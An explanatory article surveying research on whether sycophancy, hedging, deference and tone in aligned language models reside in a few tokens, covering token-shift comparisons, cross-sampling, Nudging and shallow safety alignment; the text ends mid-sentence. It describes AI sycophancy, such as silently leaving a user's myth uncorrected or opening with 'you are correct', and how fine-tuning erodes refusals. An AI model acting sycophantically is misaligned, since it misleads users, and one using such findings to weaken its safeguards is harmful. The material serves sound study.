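# Are hedging, deference, sycophancy and tone in language models localized in a few tokens or spread through style?

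## What would it mean for a property of an answer to sit in a few tokens?

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies first train them on an enormous body of ordinary text, then train them further to act as assistants. The further training changes what a model is good for and how it sounds. It affects how often the model qualifies its claims (hedging), how readily it gives way to the user (deference), whether it agrees or flatters when it should not (sycophancy), and what attitude its answers convey (tone).

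Researchers disagree about where in an answer such changes appear. Hedging may come down to a handful of words like "probably", in which case a person could mark those words and a developer could train the model on them one by one. Or it may depend on how often ordinary words like "but" and "the" appear, how sentences fit together, and what the answer leaves out, in which case there is no short list of words to mark.

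### How a model writes, and what alignment changes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Goldfish can remember things for", it might give "months" a probability of 0.3 and "a" a probability of 0.2, with the rest divided among thousands of less likely tokens. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes several hundred such choices, and each choice depends on the ones before it.

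A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text, so it makes a poor assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that a base model faced with a question may repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or answer in a form people dislike. To get an aligned model, one that acts as an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They often follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices and score any answer, and the developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of preferred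 and rejected answers. In the standard forms of RLHF and DPO, people judge the whole answer without marking which words led to their judgement.

Base and aligned models assign probabilities to the same tokens, so a researcher can give both models the same text and compare their probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For an aligned distribution P and a base distribution Q, it is the sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v)/Q(v)), which is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose that at the start of an answer the aligned model gives "Great" a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.01, while the relative odds of all other tokens are the same in both. The divergence at that position is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

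### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A hedge here means an expression that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "it seems". In *Hedges*, the linguist George Lakoff (1973) defined hedges more broadly as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". His examples include "strictly speaking", which makes a claim more precise, and the suffix "-ish", which is only part of a word. He also observed that the effect of a hedge depends on what it modifies. Calling a chicken "sort of a bird" is roughly true, but saying the same of a robin is false, because a robin is clearly a bird.

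Deference means giving way to another person's standing or judgement. It can appear in the wording ("you would know better than I do") or in the substance, as when a speaker drops a verdict because the other person disagrees. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user in a way that makes the answer less accurate or the advice less sound. Tone is the attitude an answer conveys towards the reader, such as warmth or formality.

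Wording and substance vary independently. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who likes a poem and asks whether the model likes it too. Without the user's opinion, the model would judge the poem to be bad. It can politely acknowledge why someone might enjoy the poem and then point out serious flaws, without being sycophantic. The curt answer "I like the poem" is sycophantic, because it replaces the model's own verdict with the user's preference.

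Measures of sycophancy do not always capture this difference. Isley and colleagues took comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept comments that said the poster was in the wrong, and had a language model rewrite each one to show more willingness to engage with the poster's view, which people commonly signal by hedging and by acknowledging the other side. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of the rewrites. Common measures of "social sycophancy", which count features such as validation and indirectness, still scored the rewrites as substantially more sycophantic than the originals. A researcher who used such a measure to look for the words that make an answer sycophantic might well find words that only make it polite.

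The curt answer about the poem raises a further difficulty, because its four words are sycophantic only in comparison with what the model would have said to someone who had expressed no opinion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as requiring a cue from the user, a shift in the answer towards that cue, and harm to accuracy, independent reasoning or correction. The cue is outside the answer, and the shift can be seen only by comparing the answer with another one.

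Flattery looks easier to locate, since it consists of words on the page. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from agreement, because a model can disagree while praising too much, or agree without praising at all. They had annotators label praise sentence by sentence, and two people working independently agreed reasonably well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But whether praise is excessive can't be judged from the sentence alone, because it depends on who receives the praise and for what. Congratulating a small child on adding 5 and 5 is fine, but congratulating a mathematics professor on it is excessive. Their score therefore takes the amount of praise in the answer and subtracts the amount that the user's contribution and expected ability warrant, counting any negative result as zero.

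Specialists disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone or the avoidance of criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral. Some of the disagreement about where sycophancy appears in an answer is therefore disagreement about what the word covers.

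### Four senses of "localized"

Even with the properties kept apart, the claim that one of them is localized in a few tokens can mean quite different things.

It may mean that training changed the model's *predictions*, its next-token probabilities, at only a few positions. To test this, Lin and colleagues had an aligned model write an answer. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position shifted if that token fell outside the base model's top three. Shifted positions were a small minority in the models they compared, and often held words like "Thank", "However" and "Great".

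Saying that a property sits in a few tokens may also be a claim about *marking*, meaning that a reader can point to the property. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight the spans (continuous stretches of text) that they liked or disliked in an answer, as if pointing them out to someone else. When several people annotated the same answers, they agreed moderately on which of two answers was better, but their agreement on the exact spans was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues do not interpret this as real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault and an annotator might endorse a colleague's highlights. That seems right, but it also means that one person's highlights are weak evidence that the property is absent from the rest of the text.

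The tokens a reader highlights can differ from those where a base model and its tuned version make different predictions. A reader annoyed by "Great question!" will highlight the whole exclamation, but the predictions may differ only at "Great", because the base model would also easily guess "question" after it. A reader may also highlight a factual error that training did not introduce, because both models favour the same wrong word at that position.

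A third kind of claim, about *intervention*, is that changing a few tokens is enough to produce or remove the property. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes experiments that swap selected tokens between a base model and a version of it trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers. In a simpler case from Lin and colleagues, a base model could fluently answer a question about dog breeds once the answer began "Thank you for asking! The". Those words set off the answer but contain no information about dogs, so its content comes from elsewhere. Producing a property by changing a few tokens therefore does not show that the property is located in those tokens.

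The remaining sense is about *representation* inside the model. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a direction in the space of possible activations along which they can measure or change a property. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) applies this approach to sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise and finds that an experimenter can increase one without the other. A property could be very compact in this sense and still affect the whole text, because pushing the activations along a single direction at every token can slightly change the odds of every word in the answer.

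### Spread and structural

A property that is not in a few tokens could be in at least two other places, and these require different tools.

The property could be *spread* over many tokens as a small change in how often ordinary words occur. Suppose training raises the probability of some function word (a grammatical word such as "the", "of" or "I") from 0.25 to 0.30 wherever the word might come up, without changing the other words' relative odds. The KL divergence at each such position is then about 0.006 nats, so it takes roughly 250 of them to equal the single "Great" in the earlier example. No reader would notice the change at any one position, and a test based on ranks would also miss it if the word was already among the base model's top three, but counting words over many answers would find it.

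The property could also be *structural*, meaning that it depends on word order, which clause a fact goes in, the order of the points, or what is left out. Word counts can miss this too, because two texts may contain the same words in a different arrangement. In *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, Baker and Wagner (1987) showed that such differences affect whether people notice a falsehood. They played 64 recorded sentences to 32 undergraduates, who had to call each one true or false. Some sentences put a false claim in the main clause, such as that only humans have livers, and a true one in a "which" clause, such as that heavy drinking often damages the liver. Other versions swapped the two. The students caught an average of 16.00 out of 18 falsehoods in main clauses and 14.59 out of 18 in subordinate clauses. The gap is modest, but the students had been told to look for falsehoods,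 and Baker and Wagner expected a larger gap in everyday reading.

### One false belief, five answers

Suppose a user writes that goldfish have a three-second memory and asks what kind of tank to buy for one. The belief is a myth. Culum Brown, a fish cognition specialist at Macquarie University, says in Live Science's *Do goldfish really have a 3-second memory?* that goldfish remember things for weeks, months and even years. Discover Wildlife's *Do goldfish really only have a 3 second memory?* describes experiments at Plymouth University in which goldfish learned to push a lever for food during the one hour of the day when it worked. Live Science suggests a large tank with things to explore and companion fish. Here are five ways to reply based on these facts.

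| Version | Answer | What an annotator could highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Goldfish remember things for months, not three seconds. Give yours a large tank with objects to explore and companion fish. | The first sentence, as a welcome correction |
| Added hedge | Goldfish probably remember things for months, not three seconds. Give yours a large tank with objects to explore and companion fish. | "probably" |
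| Opening praise | What a thoughtful question! Goldfish remember things for months, not three seconds. Give yours a large tank with objects to explore and companion fish. | "What a thoughtful question!" |
| Buried correction | Give yours a large tank with objects to explore and companion fish, since goldfish remember things for months, not three seconds. | The "since" clause, though every word in it is true |
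| Correction left out | Give yours a large tank with objects to explore and companion fish. | Nothing |

The hedged and neutral answers form a minimal pair, meaning they are identical except for one edited span. This is the best case for marking and training such properties word by word. Even here, recognizing "probably" as a fault requires knowing that the evidence against the three-second figure for goldfish memory is overwhelming, so the hedge understates it. If the question were open, the same word would be appropriate.

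The praise is just as easy to mark. Deleting it restores the neutral answer exactly. The correction is still there, so the praise is flattery without agreement. Whether it is excessive depends on who the user is, for example a six-year-old or a professional aquarium keeper.

The buried correction is harder to mark. Apart from capitalization and punctuation, the answer differs from the neutral one only in the added word "since" and the order of its parts. An annotator can highlight the last clause and write "this should come first", but the highlighted words have nothing wrong with them. Baker and Wagner tested falsehoods, not corrections, but their result suggests that a reader may give the clause less attention at the end than at the front.

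By most accounts, the last answer is the sycophantic one, even though everything it says is sound advice. Ye and colleagues classify continuing without correcting a user's error as an implicit form of sycophancy towards a factual belief, and they note that implicit forms lack a clearly identifiable point of disagreement. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators complain that a passage "feels generic or incomplete" or misses other perspectives, but annotators had to attach the complaint to a span of the existing text. They answered questions about the answer as a whole separately.

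People who check machine translations have already found ways to mark missing text. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), annotators mark errors in the translation and use a special tag for missing material. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), a collection of annotated translations into Chinese languages, annotators write the missing words into the translation and then highlight them. Both methods rely on a source sentence that shows what should be there, and the goldfish answer has none. To notice that a correction is missing, an annotator has to reread the user's message, know that it contains a myth, and judge that the myth deserved a correction.

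In the sense of prediction, however, the omission is detectable. The last two answers are identical up to "companion fish", where one continues with a comma and the other with a full stop. A comparison of two models might therefore show the missing correction as a change in the probability of one punctuation mark, which no annotator would think to highlight. Probabilities might also change at the first word, since opening with "Give" instead of "Goldfish" already leaves out one possible correction.

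## At which tokens do aligned models differ from their base models?

In 2023, Lin and colleagues published a method for comparing an aligned model's predictions with its base model's. They concluded that alignment mainly changes a small set of stylistic words, and that the knowledge in an answer comes from the base model. Several research groups have reused the method. Later studies have also found that training shifts few tokens, but that alone doesn't show that only style has changed.

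### How the comparison works

The aligned model writes its answer by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. A token's base rank is its place in the base model's ranking at that position. Lin and colleagues call a token unshifted if its base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. Whatever its rank, the aligned model's token stays in the text, and the base model then ranks tokens for the next position.

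Here is how the start of an answer to the goldfish question might come out, with invented ranks:

| Answer so far | Aligned model's next token | Base rank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | "Great" | 40 | Shifted |
| Great | "question" | 1 | Unshifted |
| Great question | "!" | 2, after the full stop | Marginal |
| Great question! | "Goldfish" | 1 | Unshifted |

Given a question q and the aligned model's answer, with tokens o₁, o₂ and so on, both models predict token oₜ from q followed by o₁ to oₜ₋₁. At each position, the comparison shows what the base model would write if it took over for one token.

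The two models received the question in different templates, the fixed wording and markers that surround a message. Llama-2-chat's template included a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, while the base model's template only marked off the query and the answer. Some of the difference that Lin and colleagues measured may therefore come from the instructions and the layout, not from training.

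### The results from 2023

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 prompts, of which 800 tested helpfulness on topics from everyday life to medicine and 200 were meant to elicit harmful answers. The aligned models were small ones from that time, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Llama-2-chat had gone through both SFT and RLHF. Vicuna, built on the same Llama 2 base model, and Mistral-Instruct, built on the Mistral base model, had gone through only SFT.

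For Llama-2-chat, 77.7% of tokens were the base model's first choice, 14.5% were its second or third, and the remaining 7.8% were shifted, meaning they ranked below its top three. The shifted share was lower for the other two models, at 4.8% for Vicuna and 5.2% for Mistral-Instruct. A 300-token answer from Llama-2-chat would contain about 23 shifted tokens on average.

Many of the frequently shifted tokens are typical of chatbot answers. "Thank", "Hello", "Great" and "glad" make an answer sound friendly. "Sorry", "cannot" and "apolog" (the beginning of "apologize") belong to refusals. "Here" and the number 1 often lead into a list, and "Rem" begins the word "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Words that stated facts mostly fell at unshifted positions. For example, in an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model's first choice of token matched the aligned model's at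 "Chihuahua" and at the breed's weight and length.

However, the "stylistic" category includes tokens that affect more than style. A token that starts a list determines the structure of everything after it, and "cannot" may determine whether the user gets an answer at all. When Lin and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat for a twist for a murder mystery, it replied that it could not promote harmful activities and suggested organizing a scavenger hunt or a writing workshop instead.

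The list also depends on the choice of prompts. A fifth of them were attempts to get harmful answers. Without these, refusals would be rarer, and words like "sorry" would presumably shift less often. We can learn little about hedging from the lists. They include "typically", which weakens a claim, but also "always" and "never", which strengthen one. "Probably" is absent, but Lin and colleagues printed only part of each list, so this is weak evidence that alignment doesn't affect the word's use.

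All three lists begin with the marker that a model produces to end its answer. Where a model stops determines how long the answer is and what it leaves out, though the marker isn't a stylistic word in the ordinary sense. It may rank first partly because the base model's template enclosed the answer in backticks, a punctuation mark common in code, so the base model was likely to predict closing backticks where the aligned model stopped.

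The models also differed less later in the answers. Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, the KL divergence fell with token position, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose, in places to nearly 1 towards the end. That token's average rank in the base model's predictions dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment matters more for early tokens than for later ones.

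Averages by absolute position can mislead because answers differ in length. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which uses the same three classes to study reasoning models, warns of this problem in long reasoning texts, but it applies to chat too. The average at token 400 covers only answers that reach 400 tokens, and these may be unusual, such as long lists with predictable formatting.

### The same method applied to other training

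Most later work applies the method to training in a subject or in reasoning, so it can be used to check the 2023 conclusion. If a small share of shifted tokens meant that training had changed only style, training a model on medicine should shift a much larger share.

A small share of shifted tokens doesn't mean that training changed only style. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) continued the training of base models on medical and mathematical text. They compared full training, which updates every parameter, with their own method, which copies some of the model's layers and trains only the copies. On questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, full medical training shifted 5.61% of tokens, which is between the figures for Mistral-Instruct and Llama-2-chat. Their own method shifted only 2.18%, but it raised one Llama model's score on a Chinese medical exam from 35.61% to 61.78%,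 so its effects can't have been confined to style.

The prominent shifted words under the new method were subject terms, such as "diagnosis" and "prescription" in medicine and "theorem" in mathematics. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues gave prominence to the words that had climbed furthest from their base rank, and rare technical terms have more room to climb than common words like "However". Under full medical training, the most strongly shifted tokens had no clear connection with medicine.

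*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found similar shares of shifted tokens after training in reasoning. The models were trained on programming-contest problems rewritten as everyday stories with a calculation to solve. SFT shifted 5.5% of tokens, and reinforcement learning shifted 0.2%. The shifted words included "requested" and "algorithm" after SFT, and "count" and "sum" after reinforcement learning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics changed fewer token ranks than SFT did.

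| Source | Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-chat, SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Vicuna, SFT | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct, SFT | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *ADEPT* | Medicine, all parameters | 75.59% | 18.80% | 5.61% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *ADEPT* | Medicine, copied layers only | 88.78% | 9.04% | 2.18% |
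| Zhang and colleagues, *ADEPT* | Mathematics, all parameters | 85.45% | 10.18% | 4.37% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *ADEPT* | Mathematics, copied layers only | 91.51% | 7.25% | 1.24% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *The Imitation Game* | Reasoning, SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *The Imitation Game* | Reasoning, reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

These figures come from different models and prompts, so small gaps between rows mean little. But every kind of training in the table left more than 90% of tokens within the base model's top three. The claim that alignment is a matter of style therefore has to rest on which words shift, rather than on how few do.

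*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which writes out long working before it answers. As the model solved problems, the study checked at each position whether a model with 1.5 billion parameters would have made the same first choice of token. Frequent mismatches included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". "Perhaps" and "maybe" are hedges, but here they are part of the model's working on mathematics and science problems and do not qualify advice to a user.

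Mismatches were most common at the start of sentences, where the rate fell from about 0.4 to 0.15 within the first several tokens. They also continued throughout the answer, with the rate dropping to about 0.2 and then rising back to around 0.3. The difference in size between the models probably doesn't explain this, because a small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout.

Li and colleagues also compared an ordinary chat model with its base model. The mismatch rate declined over the answer and stayed low, as in the 2023 study. Within sentences, however, mismatches were spread fairly evenly. This is some evidence against the idea that alignment mainly changes words like "However" and "Here", which usually open a sentence. It doesn't refute the idea, because Li and colleagues counted every departure from the base model's first choice, including those that the 2023 method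 classes as marginal. For Llama-2-chat, marginal tokens were almost twice as common as shifted ones, and the two kinds may well occur at different positions in a sentence.

### Agreement on borrowed words

The comparison can understate how much the two models differ. When the base model predicts the twentieth token of an answer, its context already includes nineteen tokens generated by the aligned model. If its prediction matches the aligned model's, that may be only because those nineteen tokens made the twentieth easy to predict.

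A base model that matches most of an answer one token at a time might still never have written that answer itself. If the base model matched Llama-2-chat at each position with probability 0.777, independently of the other positions, it would write the same first ten tokens in only about 8% of answers (0.777 to the tenth power). This estimate is rough, because the positions are not independent and agreement is lower than average at the start.

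An example from Lin and colleagues illustrates the problem, although they use it to make a different point. When they asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, Mistral-Instruct answered that the company was still called Facebook, Inc. The Mistral base model, prompted with a few example conversations, correctly answered that the company had become Meta Platforms. Suppose the base model is then given the wrong answer token by token. After "No, Facebook corporation did not change its name. It is still called", the obvious next word is "Facebook", even for a model that would give the new name in its own answer. The comparison would probably class that word as unshifted, and a reader of the results might conclude that training had not changed the model's knowledge of the company.

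Sycophantic agreement could look much the same. Suppose a user proposes a bad plan, and the aligned model begins with "Yes" where the base model would more likely begin with "No". After "Yes", both models may list the same advantages of the plan. Nearly every token of the answer would then be unshifted, even though the whole answer is sycophantic.

This doesn't make the measurement wrong. For any answer, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum over its tokens:

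log [P(answer) / Q(answer)] = Σₜ log [P(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁) / Q(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁)]

Here P is the aligned model and Q is the base model. Scoring each token after the aligned model's own preceding words correctly measures how much less probable the whole answer is under the base model. It is harder to tell from the individual terms where alignment is located, because when training changes the course of an answer, most of the sum falls on the token where the new course becomes apparent, and the sentences that follow from it contribute very little.

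The fall in divergence along an answer is open to the same doubt. Lin and colleagues observe that base models behave much like aligned ones after a suitable opening, and reasonably infer that base models already have the knowledge to follow instructions. But the later agreement could come from the opening, in which case it does not show that alignment matters less later in the answer. Divergence does not always fall, since Li and colleagues found that reasoning models keep diverging from ordinary ones however much of the answer the other model has been given. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to let the base model generate its own text, as in experiments that swap tokens between models.

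### What ranks hide

Base rank is also a coarse measure of probability. In the example of the bad plan, suppose the base model gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and "Yes" 0.1, while the aligned model gives "Yes" 0.9. "Yes" is the base model's second choice, so the method classes it as marginal. If every later token is the base model's first choice, the answer contains no shifted tokens even though it is sycophantic.

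Probabilities can change a lot even when the new first choice was already among the base model's top three. *Sparse but Critical* found that this was typical at the positions where reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had changed the probabilities most. The class of marginal tokens includes both these large changes and near-ties. A second-ranked token may have a probability of 0.4, or of 0.01 if the base model gives nearly all the probability to its first choice.

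Comparing ranks can also miss a small change spread over many positions. Suppose training raises the probability of an ordinary word from 0.30 to 0.33 without changing the relative odds of the other words. The KL divergence at each such position is about 0.0021 nats, so 300 of them add up to about 0.63 nats. A single position where training raises "Thank" from 0.01 to 0.90 contributes about 3.8 nats, six times as much, and would count as shifted if at least three other words were more probable in the base model. The 300 positions with small changes might never count as shifted. If the favoured word was already the base model's first choice at each of them, both models would write the same word in all 300 places under greedy decoding, and the change would appear only with random sampling.

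Even then, the difference would be hard to see in one answer. At 300 such positions, the favoured words would appear about 99 times instead of 90, and the count commonly varies by about 8 by chance. Over 100 answers, they would appear about 9,900 times instead of 9,000, but the count would typically vary by only about 80 by chance.

The calculation doesn't show that small changes outweigh large ones. If each of the roughly 23 shifted tokens in a 300-token answer from Llama-2-chat contributed 3.8 nats, they would add up to about 87 nats, far more than 0.63. Many surely contribute less, but the conspicuous words could easily account for most of the difference between the models on this measure. Divergence doesn't measure importance to a reader, though, and a slight change in how often function words appear could still give a model a recognizable style.

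Lin and colleagues computed the KL divergence at each position, which would register these small changes, but they used it to show that the two models' predictions grow closer as the answer goes on. They relied on ranks to decide which words had shifted. Their lists of shifted words are therefore best suited to finding words that alignment made much more likely, and poorly suited to finding words that it made slightly more likely everywhere or removed. If a base model would have written "Actually, that's a myth" and the aligned model goes straight to the advice about tanks, "myth" would not appear on any list, because only words that the aligned model wrote receive a rank.

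## Does changing only a few tokens change the behaviour?

Comparing two models' predictions on a fixed text can show where they differ, but not which differences affect behaviour. To find out, researchers must change some tokens, let a model continue from the altered text, and see whether its behaviour changes. Several groups have tried this with mathematics, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. In all three cases a small share of tokens had a large effect, though the tokens themselves often showed little of the behaviour they produced.

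### Swapping tokens between two models

*Sparse but Critical*, a paper from Alibaba, studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on checkable tasks. Its method, cross-sampling, uses two models to write one answer. One model writes by default. Before each token, the software compares both models' next-token probabilities. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it takes that token from the other model. The default model then continues from the altered text.

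The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 nats for distributions with no tokens in common. It is about 0.19 for the earlier example of "Great", whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5, but only about 0.0016 for the function word that rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The Alibaba team elsewhere treats values above 0.1 as high, and a threshold of that size would swap "Great" but not the function word.

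They first measured how common large differences are, using Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and testing on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One version was trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, which puts fewer limits on how far a model can move from its base. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. When the team applied SFT to the same base model, far more positions had a high divergence, and they were spread throughout the answer. Further training therefore doesn't always confine large changes to a few positions.

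Many of the words at the divergent positions were function words. "The" was among the most frequent, yet the two models hardly differed at the great majority of places where it occurred. A list of affected words would therefore be a poor guide to where training had an effect, because a word that is a routine choice in one sentence can determine how the solution continues in another.

In forward cross-sampling, the base model writes and the trained model supplies the swapped tokens. In reverse cross-sampling, the roles are switched. The team also limited the number of swaps, after which the model writing the answer finished it alone. The table gives the average number of swaps per answer that roughly closed the gap between the models, not counting swaps that left the token unchanged.

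| Exam | Default writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | Above 14% |
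| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | Below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | DAPO | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | Above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | Below 4.5% |

On AIME 2025, swapping in 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's score above the SimpleRL model's own 12.7%. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was decisive. The first few swaps had a measurable effect.

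The tokens that ruined a solution were mostly reasonable ones. The base model's word and the trained model's word often looked interchangeable to a human reader, but they led to different solutions. Changing a few tokens was enough to change the outcome, even though someone reading the finished answer could not have picked out those tokens.

The second model contributes more than the small counts suggest. The software runs it at every position, and its predictions help determine where to swap as well as which token to insert. Thirty-eight tokens would be of little use without their positions, especially if many are words like "the".

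### Supplying a word when the base model is unsure

Cross-sampling needs a trained version of the model under study. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) showed that a much smaller aligned model can supply the tokens instead, and that the base model's uncertainty can determine where to insert them.

They began with the base-rank method and found that base models tended to be unsure at shifted positions. On a set of school mathematics problems, when Llama-2-70b gave its top token a probability below 0.1, it disagreed with its aligned version more than 90% of the time. A probability cut-off of 0.5 caught over 80% of the shifted positions while flagging only 11% of all positions.

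In Nudging, the base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4 in the main experiments). The small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model resumes. The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Model family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Large base model with Nudging | Large aligned model |
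|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 and 7 billion parameters) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27 and 2 billion) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7 and 1 billion) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases the small aligned model supplied about 10% of the tokens, and for Gemma 2 about 5%. These were largely formatting and transitions, such as "Great", "1." and "Here". One task was to join the last letters of several words. The large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small aligned model 4.7%, but together they solved 86%. Using a larger base model helped a great deal, while using a larger aligned model made little difference. The ability evidently came mostly from the base model, and the aligned model's words led it to use that ability.

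Some of the improvement may come from how the answers were scored. For mathematics, Fei and colleagues scored the last number in the text, so a base model's correct answer could count as wrong if the model then invented another question. With Nudging, the aligned model can end the answer before this happens. This may help explain why the large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of the school mathematics problems alone but 74.6% with Nudging.

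Fei and colleagues also tested everyday requests, where GPT-4o rated the nudged answers about as highly as those of the large aligned models. They did not measure hedging, deference or sycophancy, but one of their examples suggests that a few supplied words can bring in an assistant's deferential manner along with its helpfulness, though it can't show how often this happens. A user asks whether forcing people to change their passwords every few months really helps with security. The Llama base model alone answers bluntly that it doesn't. With Nudging, the answer opens with "you are correct", although the user only asked a question.

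### Refusals and their opening words

The first few tokens of an answer have an especially large effect on refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model did not tend to begin this way, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests.

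Qi and colleagues then began the base models' answers with the opening words of a refusal and let the models continue. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. "I apologize" alone was less effective, leaving about 14% of answers harmful for both models. The base models had received no safety training, but ordinary text contains many refusals, and people who begin to refuse rarely go on to do what was asked.

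To test whether safety training relied on this, Qi and colleagues took answers that complied with the harmful requests and compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each token. The KL divergence between the predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The aligned models gave the beginning of a harmful answer a much lower probability than the base models did, but predicted its continuation similarly. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

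Lin and colleagues measured divergence along the aligned model's own answers, where the opening alone could explain later agreement. Here, the aligned model would not have written the text, so agreement later in it means that training left the model's predictions there largely unchanged.

Ordinary training provides little signal for learning more than the opening of an answer. People who write example refusals for SFT normally refuse from the start rather than begin to help and then stop. In RLHF, once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so the reward model rarely has one to penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the same effect. Once an answer is under way, the base model already assigns high probability to continuing in the same vein. Under the paper's assumptions,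 the training signal from SFT or DPO is then weak at late positions and stays weak throughout training.

As the first of two remedies, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal after up to 100 tokens. This made the model diverge more from the base model at later token positions and only slightly reduced its general usefulness. Its answers beat an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

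The second remedy leaves refusals dependent on the opening of the answer, but protects that opening from later training. Companies often train an aligned model further for a particular job, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They then repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions at the first five tokens and a weak one at later tokens. This time the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Protecting mainly the first five tokens was enough to keep most of the refusals.

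### Refusal deeper in the answer

Refusal does not have to be so shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three models whose built-in refusals had been removed and retrained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They trained one group of models on the pairs in random order. For another, they sorted the pairs from easy to hard, based on how well the model distinguished safe from unsafe answers before retraining, and at each new stage they measured changes against the model from the previous stage instead of the original one.

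They then took 200 unsafe answers and measured how strongly training had suppressed each token:

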